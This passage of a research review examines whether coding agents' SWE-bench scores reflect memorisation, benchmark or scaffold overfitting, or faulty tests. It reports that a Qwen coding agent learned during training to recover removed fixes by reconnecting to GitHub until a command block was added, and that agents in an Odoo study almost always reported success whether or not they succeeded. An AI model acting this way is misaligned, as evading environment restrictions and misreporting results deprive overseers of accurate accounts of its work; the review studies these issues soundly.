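The first experiment checked what models remembered about SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each issue into pieces and revealed them to the model in rounds, from broad to specific, starting with the task's ID and a few pieces. The model had no access to the repository, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts looked for correct details that had not yet appeared in the prompt, and classified them as recall of files or symbols, of the repair logic, or of the patch or tests themselves. The larger figure given in the previous section, some recall on over 65% of tasks, is weak evidence that models remembered the tasks, because naming a file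 was apparently enough to count.

SchrodingerRepo then changes each task in up to four ways:

- *Rewording the issue.* One language model paraphrases and reorders the text, and another checks that nothing important is missing.
- *Renaming.* A program collects the project's own names for files, classes, functions and variables, splits them into words and replaces each word consistently. `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, for example, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" wherever else it occurs. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same.
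- *Reordering.* The tool shuffles functions, classes and methods within a file, except where one has to come before another.
- *Rewriting.* A language model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form with the same behaviour, including the bug.

The renaming leaves the files on disk unchanged. A translator replaces every name in the text the agent reads, then restores the original names in the agent's commands before they run. The researchers limited reordering and rewriting to the files and code that the gold patch affects, because changing whole repositories would have cost too much.

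A disguised task is useful only if it is still the same task. For reordered and rewritten code, the researchers ran the project's tests and kept a version only if the tests for the bug still failed and all the others still passed. They couldn't check the renaming this way because renaming doesn't change the code. Instead, they limited the translator to names that had already appeared in the run, and human reviewers inspected 100 random tasks for each of the four changes. A mistranslated command could still have occasionally made an agent fail a task.

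The agents ran in mini-swe-agent with a limit of 250 actions. Each result for a disguised repository is an average over three versions with different random seeds. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | Original | Reworded issue | New names | New order | Rewritten code | All four | Actions per run, original | Actions per run, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 | 20.5 | 33.1 |
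| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 | 51.0 | 92.4 |

With all four changes, the models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Gemini lost the most, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its result isn't comparable with the others. Renaming accounted for most of the loss, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points by itself. Adding the other three changes didn't change DeepSeek's score any further.

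Rewording the issue did not affect the two GPT models' scores, so they don't seem to need the benchmark's exact wording to trigger a memory. Rewriting the code around the bug lowered scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The drop should have been much larger if agents had often been pasting in memorised patches, because the old lines would no longer fit. An agent could still adapt a remembered idea to the new code, but the pattern suggests that the agents benefited more from familiar or helpful names than from exact recall of the fix.

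### What the agents did with the extra steps

The researchers sorted the actions of two of the models into navigating, searching, reading, probing (running code to see how it behaves), editing and testing. The first four, which count as exploration, made up 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions and 83.6% of DeepSeek's. GPT-5.4-mini took 8.6 more actions per run, about seven of them exploratory. It mostly read and searched, while DeepSeek relied more on probing.

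The agents searched for longer in an unfamiliar project, as we would expect from a general workflow. However, the researchers counted actions without reporting their order, so we can't tell whether the agents followed the same sequence of phases. The researchers also did not vary the plan in the prompt. Removing it in a disguised repository would show whether an agent still reproduces the problem and validates its fix without those instructions or familiar names.

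One example follows the task django-11999. Django automatically creates a `get_FOO_display()` method for some fields, where FOO is the field's name, and a user complains that Django overwrites the version they wrote. With the original names, the agent lists the repository, searches `django/db/models/` for `get_.*_display` and gets two files. Code in the first file installs the method without checking whether the class already has one. After looking briefly at the second file, the agent adds the missing check. The run takes 37 actions.

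In the disguised repository, the same file is `storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py` and the methods have names like `render_..._label`. The agent lists all the Python files, looks through the directory tree, and searches the source code and tests for anything related to display. After finding the right code, it still reads the surrounding logic, the tests and the configuration files, and sets up a small reproduction. This run takes 217 actions and produces the same patch.

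So the agent could find the fix without the familiar names, but it needed 180 more actions. It finished after 217, not far from the limit of 250. On other tasks, an agent might run out of actions while searching for a bug it could have fixed, which may explain some of the lost points.

### The same disguise on newer tasks

The disguise may just make every task harder. To check, Chen and colleagues also disguised *held-out tasks*, which did not exist when the model was trained. GPT-5.4-mini attempted 110 tasks newer than its release.

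The tasks came from *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), which describes an automatic method for producing a steady supply of them. The researchers started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 repositories written mainly in Python. About 153,400 met conditions such as resolving a single issue and changing the tests.

The main difficulty in collecting tasks is getting old projects to run, which SWE-bench did by hand. SWE-rebench uses a language model to read each project's setup files, write installation instructions and correct them using the error messages. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. As in SWE-bench, at least one test has to fail before the developer's fix and pass after it. SWE-rebench released 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, mainly for training, and keeps a separate, regularly updated set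 of recent tasks for evaluation. That set started with 294 tasks, and Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, now lists 860, with new ones added every month.

A held-out task rules out a remembered fix, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations or show where the order of steps came from. SWE-rebench's standard prompt advises the agent to explore the repository, reproduce the error, edit the code and rerun the reproduction script. It also includes a note about the reproduction script ("THIS IS USUALLY A VERY GOOD FIRST STEP!"), a worked example and a final checklist. An agent that uses NRPV on the SWE-rebench leaderboard may just be following the prompt.

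New tasks may also have less fair tests. Human reviewers screened SWE-bench Verified, whereas SWE-rebench screens its tasks with a model trained on those reviewers' judgements. On a sample of 413 examples, the model judged test fairness correctly 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer. If a hidden test requires a function name that the issue never mentions, an agent can't have memorised that name for a new task, so it may fail even with a correct fix. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, but differences in difficulty and test quality could also explain why those models score lower on new tasks.

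Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each set of tasks with a disguised version of itself:

| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-rebench, March 2026 (110 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, original repository | 46.8% | 17.27% |
| Solved, disguised repository | 35.6% | 17.27% |
| Actions per run, original | 11.25 | 15.82 |
| Actions per run, disguised | 19.83 | 17.11 |
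| Change in actions | +76% | +8% |
| Change in input tokens | +255% | +22% |

The disguise lowered the model's score by 11.2 points on SWE-benchVerified but did not lower it on the new tasks. The researchers conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder in themselves, and that the score on SWE-bench Verified fell because the disguise removed familiar cues.

The unchanged score is much weaker evidence than it looks. A score of 17.27% on 110 tasks is only 19 solved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified the model lost 24% of its successes, and the same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks. Agents vary by that much without any change. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs of the same agent on 500 tasks. Scaled to 110 tasks, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs would be about

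$$1.5\times\sqrt{\frac{500}{110}}\times\sqrt{2}\approx 4.5\ \text{points},$$

or five tasks. If the disguise really did cost the model four or five tasks, there would still be roughly a one-in-six chance of seeing no loss at all. The estimate is rough, since it borrows its figure from other agents. By the same calculation, about ten runs of each version would reliably detect a loss of this size.

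The number of actions is better evidence because every run contributes to it, including failed ones. The disguise added 8.6 actions per run on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 on the new tasks. With the original names, the model also needed fewer actions on SWE-bench Verified than on the new tasks, and this advantage disappeared with the disguise. Both results fit the idea that the model was already familiar with the older projects.

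But the projects differ in other ways. Names are more useful in a huge repository such as Django, where an agent can't read everything, than in a small one where it can. Chen and colleagues found that, among the new tasks, the extra loss was greatest in widely used, long-established repositories. They attribute this to familiarity, but such repositories also tend to be large. A fairer comparison would use new issues from the SWE-bench projects, as Liang and colleagues did in their file-naming probe. The names and the size of the repository would be the same, but the model would have no old fix to remember. If the disguise caused as large a loss there, remembered fixes could not be the main reason for it.

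### Do new names remove memory or meaning?

In Django, a `QuerySet` represents a set of results from a database. A programmer who has never used Django could guess from the word "Query" that it involves fetching data, but the replacement name "Ledger" suggests accounting. Renaming can therefore remove useful information as well as a memory cue. Some replacements keep more of the meaning than others. `storage_engine` is a reasonable new name for the `db` directory, but `anchor.py` is an unhelpful one for `base.py`.

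*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) cites studies in which renaming identifiers also made human programmers perform worse, and in which experts used names as "beacons" to find their way through code. A drop in a model's performance after renaming is therefore not enough to show that the model had memorised anything.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) examined both roles of names in shorter programs. When GPT-4o summarised a Minesweeper program, it recognised the game from names such as `MinesweeperGame`. With neutral names, it described line by line how the code updates a grid, without saying what the program was for. Across a set of such programs, its summaries scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them.

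The models also had to predict what a program would output, which shouldn't depend on names. One type of renaming used words from unrelated fields such as medicine, much like "Ledger" for "Query". On competition programs, this renaming lowered the accuracy of four models by 0.7 to 16.3 points.

Le and colleagues then looked for a mistake that only memory would explain. They gave each program new inputs that led to different outputs, and counted how often the model still gave the old output. Llama 4 Maverick did this on nine of the competition programs with their original names, five when the names were replaced with strings of look-alike characters, and three when they were replaced with misleading names. The counts are small, and some models hardly made this mistake, but the results are direct evidence that names can trigger a memorised answer.

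The same method might work with coding agents. We could change the pocketclock task so that the display should switch to hours only after two hours. The 2019 fix, `seconds >= HOUR`, would then be wrong. An agent that submitted it despite clear instructions and a reproduction that showed the problem would probably be recalling the old patch.

It's unclear whether plausible but wrong names hurt a model's performance more than meaningless ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an experiment with older, smaller models in which misleading names did more harm than random strings. In Le and colleagues' competition programs, misleading names did less harm than names made of look-alike characters for all four models. The names in the original code can also mislead a model. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*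 (2026), language models searched code for known algorithms. When random names replaced the original ones, the share of real examples the models missed rose by 4 to 5 percentage points, but their positive answers became more reliable.

Chen and colleagues also asked models 144 questions about how three other projects work. The questions involved no bug to fix, so there was no patch to remember. Renaming alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 66.4. DeepSeek's score fell by less than half a point, but the model took 41% more actions. So at least some of the effect of renaming must come from something other than remembered fixes.

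Changes other than renaming can also make a program harder to work with while keeping its behaviour the same. To make SWE-bench Verified harder in this way, *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) routed imports through four intermediate files, put near-copies of the relevant file next to it, and moved constants into separate data files. The average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Moving the relevant file would also make a remembered path useless, so part of the drop may come from memorisation that no longer helps. But any agent would find such a repository harder, including one that had never seen the original.

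RepoMirage also reports that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved in the original repositories. This could be because the model was familiar with the projects or because the issue pointed to the file.

To test whether an agent relies on remembering identifiers or on understanding what they mean, researchers could make two renamed versions of each repository. `QuerySet` might become `RequestGroup` in the first, which is new but still informative, and `LedgerSuite` in the second, which is unrelated to what the class does. If performance drops equally on both versions, the problem is probably lost familiarity. If it drops substantially only on the second, the original names were mostly useful for their meaning. The synonyms would have to be unusual enough not to prompt recall of the original code.

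### Solving the same task several times

Another approach leaves the code alone and repeats the task. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, reasons that a model with a memorised fix will produce it every time, while a model that works out a solution will write it slightly differently each time. In each session the model starts a new conversation, so it can't see its earlier answers. Song measures the diversity $d$ of the resulting patches, which is 0 if they are identical, and their average similarity $\bar g$ to the gold patch, which is 1 for a perfect match. With $\sigma_g$ as the standard deviation of that similarity, the contamination score is

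$$0.5\,\bar g + 0.3\,(1-d) + 0.2\,(1-\sigma_g)$$

Song counts a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination. The experiment used nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five attempts at each by Claude Opus 4.6:

| Task | Diversity | Similarity to gold patch | Contamination score | Average output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 154 |
| django-11099 | 0.000 | 0.911 | 0.956 | 256 |
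| astropy-7606 | 0.002 | 0.283 | 0.641 | 473 |
| astropy-13236 | 0.451 | 0.297 | 0.509 | 1,156 |
| Five others | 0.557–0.714 | 0.093–0.414 | 0.368–0.529 | 1,084–1,424 |

In these sessions the model saw only the issue, not the repository, so the method repeatedly tested its memory. The scores don't describe how an agent behaves when it can read and run code. In the Django results, the model wrote the same patch five times for files it couldn't see. In separate runs with the repository, its patches for both Django tasks passed all the tests in every attempt, while its patches for the other seven tasks never passed them all.

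Three of the tasks came from OpenAI's audit, including astropy-13236, where Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted the old code rather than the fix. Opus 4.6 gave five different answers to that task, so Song considers the contamination label a false positive, at least for this model. But Opus 4.6 may remember something about the task and express it differently each time.

Identical answers can also occur without contamination. Any competent programmer would fix pocketclock by changing `>` to `>=`, so an agent that has never seen the project would probably produce the same patch in all five sessions. That patch would match the gold patch exactly and get the maximum contamination score of 1. A strong workflow makes this more likely because it helps the agent avoid wrong answers and find the one that fits the code. Even an inexact match can reach the threshold. Five identical patches add 0.5 to the score,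 so a similarity of only 0.2 to the gold patch is enough. An agent can also copy the solution from the issue without having memorised it. Song cites a manual review that found the solution in the issue or its comments for about a third of successful patches.

The choice of tasks makes these possibilities hard to exclude. Song deliberately picked control tasks that fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards solve, and hard tasks lead to longer and more varied answers. The three flagged tasks had by far the shortest answers. In all three, the model also wrote its patch without any analysis first. Song treats this as a further sign of recall, but a simple fix may not need analysis. Song reports that the method separated contaminated tasks from clean ones perfectly, but the final labels came largely from the method's own results, since one of the three suspected tasks moved to the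 clean group and a task from another group replaced it.

Diversity is even weaker evidence against memorisation in a full agent run. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same Django task, both set to always pick the most probable token. The text was identical for 93 tokens, then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second solved the task. Runs of the same agent generally diverged within the first 1% of their length, so an agent that remembers a fix may still take a different route to it every time.

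### Comparing the agent's patch with the original fix

The simplest screen compares successful patches with the gold patch, as *SWE Atlas* does for its refactoring and test-writing tasks. If $A$ is the set of lines that the agent added and $G$ the set that the developer added, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J=\frac{|A\cap G|}{|A\cup G|}$$

For refactoring, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For test writing, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

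*SWE Atlas* interprets the refactoring figures to mean that the patches share about a third to a half of their added lines. That understates the overlap, because the Jaccard similarity $J$ divides the shared lines by all the distinct lines in both patches. If two patches are equally long, they share $2J/(1+J)$ of their lines, which gives 68% for Opus 4.6 and 52% for GPT-5.4.

Even so, this much overlap needn't come from memory. Refactoring mostly moves existing code, so two people who move the same function will add many of the same lines. About two-thirds of the tasks also specify the new code's interface. Writing tests leaves more freedom in names, inputs and structure, which may be why the similarity is much lower there.

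Low similarity is good evidence that an agent didn't copy the gold patch word for word. But a low average can hide a few near-copies, and an agent can remember a solution without remembering its text. In pocketclock, an agent could recall that the fix includes the exact hour and write `if not seconds < HOUR:`. That line behaves like the developer's for every whole number of seconds, yet the two patches have no added line in common and a Jaccard similarity of 0. Sometimes a single remembered detail is enough, as with the `edit_only` parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled in OpenAI's audit.

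The comparison also can't distinguish remembering an answer from looking it up during the run. *SWE Atlas* removed the repositories' later history but had to leave internet access on, so it searched the agents' commands for signs of lookup. It found attempts to fetch files from GitHub in four of 210 runs, and all four runs failed the task.

To interpret how similar an agent's patch is to the gold patch, we need to know how similar independent solutions would be. Researchers could get such solutions from programmers who don't know the project, or from a model whose training ended before the fix existed. If the agent's patch were much closer to the gold patch than these solutions were, and shared arbitrary choices with it such as an odd variable name, the agent probably remembered the fix or looked it up. If the independent solutions were just as close, the task probably has only one sensible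 solution.

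## Workflows that fit one benchmark or one agent program

A model can overfit a benchmark without having seen any of its tasks, because its training may have included thousands of similar ones. Developers often build training tasks the way the SWE-bench team did, mostly from Python projects, and the agent attempts them in one scaffold or a few. Training then strengthens any habit that works on them, including some that fail elsewhere:

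| Feature of the training tasks | Habit it can reward | Where the habit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Long, formal issue texts | Relying on the text for the expected result | A user types one vague sentence |
| Python projects | Checking everything with short Python scripts | The project uses another language |
| Small fixes | Submitting after the first plausible edit | The same fault occurs in several files |
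| Hidden unit tests | Treating code that runs and passes tests as finished work | No test covers what the user wants |
| One scaffold | Relying on that scaffold's commands | Another scaffold has different commands |

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a share $w$ of the training tasks need an edit in one place, and the rest need edits in several. An agent can stop after its first plausible edit, or keep looking for other places with the same fault. Its success rates are

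$$r_{\text{stop}} = 0.70\,w + 0.10\,(1-w), \qquad r_{\text{look}} = 0.65\,w + 0.40\,(1-w)$$

Looking further does slightly worse on the one-place tasks because the agent sometimes makes a needless edit or runs out of steps. Stopping early has the higher average if the share of one-place tasks, $w$, is above 6/7, or about 86%. If 95% of the tasks need only one edit, reinforcement learning will favour stopping early, which solves 67% of all tasks instead of 64%. The agent then solves only a quarter as many of the harder tasks as it would by looking further. Testing it on new tasks with the same mix wouldn't reveal the problem.

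*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports some direct evidence of specialisation. Models fine-tuned on issue-repair runs did not generally improve on other tasks involving Django, or on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, though they did not necessarily get worse at them. Training can also help on tasks unlike those in SWE-bench. When Singhal and colleagues mid-trained their larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, on 280 billion tokens, its score rose from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, a set of long tasks that its creators wrote from scratch. Its scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro fell by one or two points.

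Reinforcement learning can also reward habits that depend on the test machine. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from Alibaba whose developers removed later commits from the training repositories. As training went on, the agent learned to recover the fix by reconnecting the repository to GitHub or downloading the project again. The developers then blocked any command that combined a repository link with a network tool such as `curl`. With the block in place, the average run grew from 50 to 130 turns during training.

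A related fault can arise without training. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) found that systems that write their own tests can produce patches too narrow to pass the hidden tests. Attempts to prevent this partly worked, but the systems then resolved fewer issues.

### Formal issues and short requests

Most people don't write to a coding agent the way they would write a bug report. To test whether this matters, *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) rewrote benchmark issues as the kind of message developers type, based on patterns in real interactions. But *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rewriting changed several properties of the text at once. A lower score could mean that agents depend on formal language, or only that the shorter message left out information the agents needed.

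Kim and colleagues classified the information in the opening requests of 718 real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of these requests, the user stated the problem and added at most minor context, such as a link. Only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were that sparse. In style, 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark issues were formal.

The researchers then chose 381 benchmark tasks whose issues contained every type of information they were studying. A language model sorted the sentences by type and rewrote them in a casual style, but left code, error messages and file paths unchanged. This let the researchers remove one type at a time while keeping the repository, gold patch and hidden tests the same.

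Seven models attempted the tasks three times each in mini-swe-agent. With requests as sparse and casual as real ones, they solved 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks on average, and every model lost between 4.0 and 8.0 points. The loss was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7). Four of the models also attempted the intermediate versions, which show where the loss came from:

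| Change to the request, made in order | Bug fixes (points) | Feature requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Casual wording, same information | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Remove minor context and, for bugs, the environment details and reproduction steps | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Remove the desired behaviour (bugs) or the motivation (features) | −8.0 | −3.4 |

Casual wording had no statistically significant effects, so these models don't seem to have overfitted to formal prose. SchrodingerRepo had also found that rewording issues didn't change the scores of two GPT models. Nearly all of the drop in performance on bug fixes came from leaving out what the program should do instead.

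In the pocketclock example, the sparse request would be "after an hour my timer says 60 minutes, fix it". An agent might reasonably change the display to "1:00:00", which would fail a hidden test that expects "1 hour". A human programmer could make the same choice, so failing the test isn't evidence of overfitting. The user might be happy with "1:00:00", or could have answered a question about the format.

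Leaving the reproduction steps out of the issue, by contrast, had no measurable effect. The agents apparently either found their own way to trigger the bug or didn't need to. We would expect this from agents with a general workflow, but it would be hard to explain if they had learned to copy the steps from the issue. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models available, which might be better at guessing what the user wants.

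### Changing the scaffold

A model trained in one scaffold may learn its commands along with the general method. The Qwen developers tested this by mid-training models on runs from one scaffold and evaluating them in another. More training steadily improved results in the same scaffold, but the gains carried over only partly to the other. Training on SWE-agent runs helped moderately in OpenHands, but training on runs from OpenHands, which is highly specialised for software repair, prepared models poorly for SWE-agent.

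Sometimes the problem is just the format of a command. One scaffold may expect commands in JSON and another in tags like those of a web page. The Qwen developers measured how often models formatted commands correctly under the rules of five scaffolds. GLM-4.7 did so 100% of the time in one scaffold and never in another, and GPT-5.2 ranged from 14% to 84%. A model that fails in this way may still know which file to open. DeepSeek-R1's rejected commands in the plan study were a similar case. When the Qwen developers trained their own model on more command formats, without adding data, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose.

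To see whether mid-training on their varied agent traces makes a model less dependent on its scaffold, Singhal and colleagues gave models with and without it identical fine-tuning, and tested them in several scaffolds. The smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, had 100 billion tokens of mid-training and the full fine-tuning. Super had 65 billion and a shorter version. The scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified solved:

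| Scaffold | Lightning, no mid-training | Lightning, natural data only | Lightning, natural data and agent traces | Super, no mid-training | Super, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 | 54.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 | 53.8 | 58.0 |
| Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 | 57.4 | 67.8 |
| Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
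| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Average without OpenHands | 45.8 | 47.8 | 59.0 | 54.8 | 63.3 |

Mid-training on 65 billion tokens raised Super's score by an average of 8.6 points in the five other scaffolds, but by only 0.6 in OpenHands, the one the researchers normally use for SWE-bench. Super still scored best in OpenHands, but its average shortfall in the other scaffolds shrank from 16.5 points to 8.6. A developer who tested only in OpenHands would have concluded that mid-training had almost no effect.

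For Lightning, the natural data alone added about two points outside OpenHands, and the agent traces added another 11. Singhal and colleagues did not train a model on an equal amount of data from a single scaffold, so we can't tell how much of those 11 points came from the variety of scaffolds and how much from having more agent runs.

Training with several scaffolds doesn't guarantee transfer. The developers of KAT-Coder-V2.5 also trained it with several, but *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that the released model outperformed the model it was built from in only one of two scaffolds. It scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code, the scaffold its developers had reported results for, and 0.4 points lower in OpenHands.

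Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, ran a more controlled test. (The lead author is Chenqian Le, whose group is not the one that studied names in code.) They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on runs from four scaffolds and tested it in those four and in a fifth that it had never used. They also compared two ways of turning rewards into training signals. Each run gets an *advantage*, which is positive if training should make its actions more likely:

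$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group of runs. Suppose all four attempts at a task succeed in scaffold A and all four fail in scaffold B. If the group contains all eight runs, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, so A's runs get +1 and B's get −1. Training then reinforces whatever the agent did in A, although the agent may have succeeded only because A has better tools. If each scaffold forms its own group, every reward equals its group's mean, so the task provides no training signal.

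The grouping made no clear difference. Reinforcement learning raised the average score in the four familiar scaffolds by 0.5 or 0.8 points, depending on the grouping, and produced no significant gain in the unfamiliar one. The scaffold mattered far more, with average scores ranging from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands.

The scaffold also had more influence than training on what the agent did. Le and colleagues compared how often the agent took actions such as searching, editing and testing, on a scale from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no overlap. In the same scaffold, versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning differed by at most 0.003, while a single version differed by at least 0.17 between two scaffolds. This model's working habits therefore came largely from the scaffold, but it solved fewer than one task in ten, so it may have few stable habits of its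 own.

Stronger models depend less on the scaffold, at least in their scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% or more of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a gap.

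Some of the models' habits also persisted across scaffolds. Inkling spent 42–51% of its time reading and searching in each one. GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% of its time on testing and similar checks, so its habits varied more than its score. For all three models, runs that included testing after the last edit had roughly double the odds of success. This may be because testing catches mistakes, or because struggling agents run out of time before they can test.

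Part of the improvement from training can also be in the scaffold. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the scaffold's tools changed along with the model during reinforcement learning. Removing those tools afterwards, without changing the model's weights, lowered the score by up to 7.7 points.

### Programming in an unfamiliar language

Researchers can test whether a workflow adapts by giving agents a task that ordinary training hardly covers. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, had six agents write programs in deliberately odd languages. One is Brainfuck, whose programs consist of single symbols that move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Another is Befunge-98, in which the program is a two-dimensional grid that execution can cross in any direction.

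Each language had 80 simple problems, such as sorting a list, that models solve almost perfectly in Python. The agents could run their programs any number of times and submit to the hidden tests up to three times per problem.

The best agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing the code directly. Nothing in the prompt suggested this approach. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. The agent then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed. In Python, it could name each memory cell and reuse working code instead of tracking the pointer's position by hand.

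When the researchers forbade generators, Opus 4.6's score on Brainfuck fell from 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. Generators in JavaScript worked about as well as those in Python. The researchers then tried to pass the method on to weaker agents, either as written advice or as the same advice with a small library of helper code. The library contained no solutions to the problems. These are the numbers solved out of 80:

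| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | Brainfuck, advice | Brainfuck, advice and code | Befunge-98, no help | Befunge-98, advice | Befunge-98, advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Agents gained little from written advice to build a generator, test it locally and correct its parts instead of patching the output. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use the method once they had the helper code, so their main difficulty was building the tools it required. Haiku 4.5 could not use the method even with the code. The standard plan was also limited by agents' ability to carry out its steps when they wrote bad reproduction tests.

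The strong agents kept their usual cycle of writing, running and correcting code, but changed what they wrote when the direct approach failed. This adaptation relied on turning an unfamiliar task into a Python or JavaScript task, so an agent without a familiar language to fall back on might have done much worse.

The six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but their averages over four unusual languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest average, despite solving 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Its training may have fitted it closely to ordinary repairs, or it may have been weaker at the long, careful bookkeeping that the unusual languages also require and no more overfitted than the others.

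### Code that runs but does the wrong thing

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, tested coding agents on tasks outside software development. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage orders, stock and staff. The agents, based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote scripts to read and change the company's records. A typical task was to supply chairs to two customers by different deadlines, within their budgets and at a profit margin of at least 25%. A separate program checked the final database.

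On ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier, Sonnet 4.5 scored over 80%. Performance broke down as the researchers added constraints. In one task, the agent had to buy only from American suppliers. Its script ran without errors, but it chose suppliers by looking for words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names instead of checking the country recorded for each one in the database.

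The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues blame the feedback in training, where a failing program produces an error message and a working one passes its tests. They think the agents learned to treat code that runs as a completed task. Odoo returns an error when an agent misspells a field name, but not when it breaks a company policy.

This would be a rigid default, in which the agent keeps the form of validation but not its purpose. Checking the order properly would have taken one more query, to look up the country of each chosen supplier. Sonnet 4.5 had often checked its edits on SWE-bench Pro, so it had the habit. But those projects came with test suites, while in Odoo the agent had to decide for itself what to check.

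The explanation is plausible but untested. The study covered only 20 scenarios, and the agents received little documentation, so some errors may have come from ignorance of Odoo. People also make overconfident mistakes in unfamiliar software. Researchers could test the explanation by having Odoo report policy violations as errors. If the agents then corrected their work, they would have been able to do the task but relied too much on error messages to judge when it was finished.

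### When the tests are at fault

If a model scores much lower on a new benchmark than on an old one, overfitting to the old one is an obvious suspect. But the new benchmark may be marking correct work as wrong. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, using language models to look for faults and 23 software engineers to judge what they found. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, and released the remaining 642 as SWE-Bench Pro V2:

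| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading program or test machine decides the result regardless of the patch | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| The tests require something the task never states | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| The task contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| The task gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| The tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Too high |
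| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

Of the 480 tasks, 403 have faults that can make a correct patch fail. Many of these faults probably affected few runs. For example, the grading program sometimes ran out of memory when it ran a project's entire test suite. The figure of 480 is therefore not an estimate of how many tasks were impossible.

In one task, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test required its folder name without the ending (`Sample` for `Sample.app`). The original description didn't include this requirement, and every agent failed. After the engineers added it, all five systems they tested passed.

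Frontier systems now solve almost all of the repaired tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4%, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 96.9%. The weakest of the 11 systems, Claude Haiku 5.5 in mini-swe-agent, solved 87.2%.

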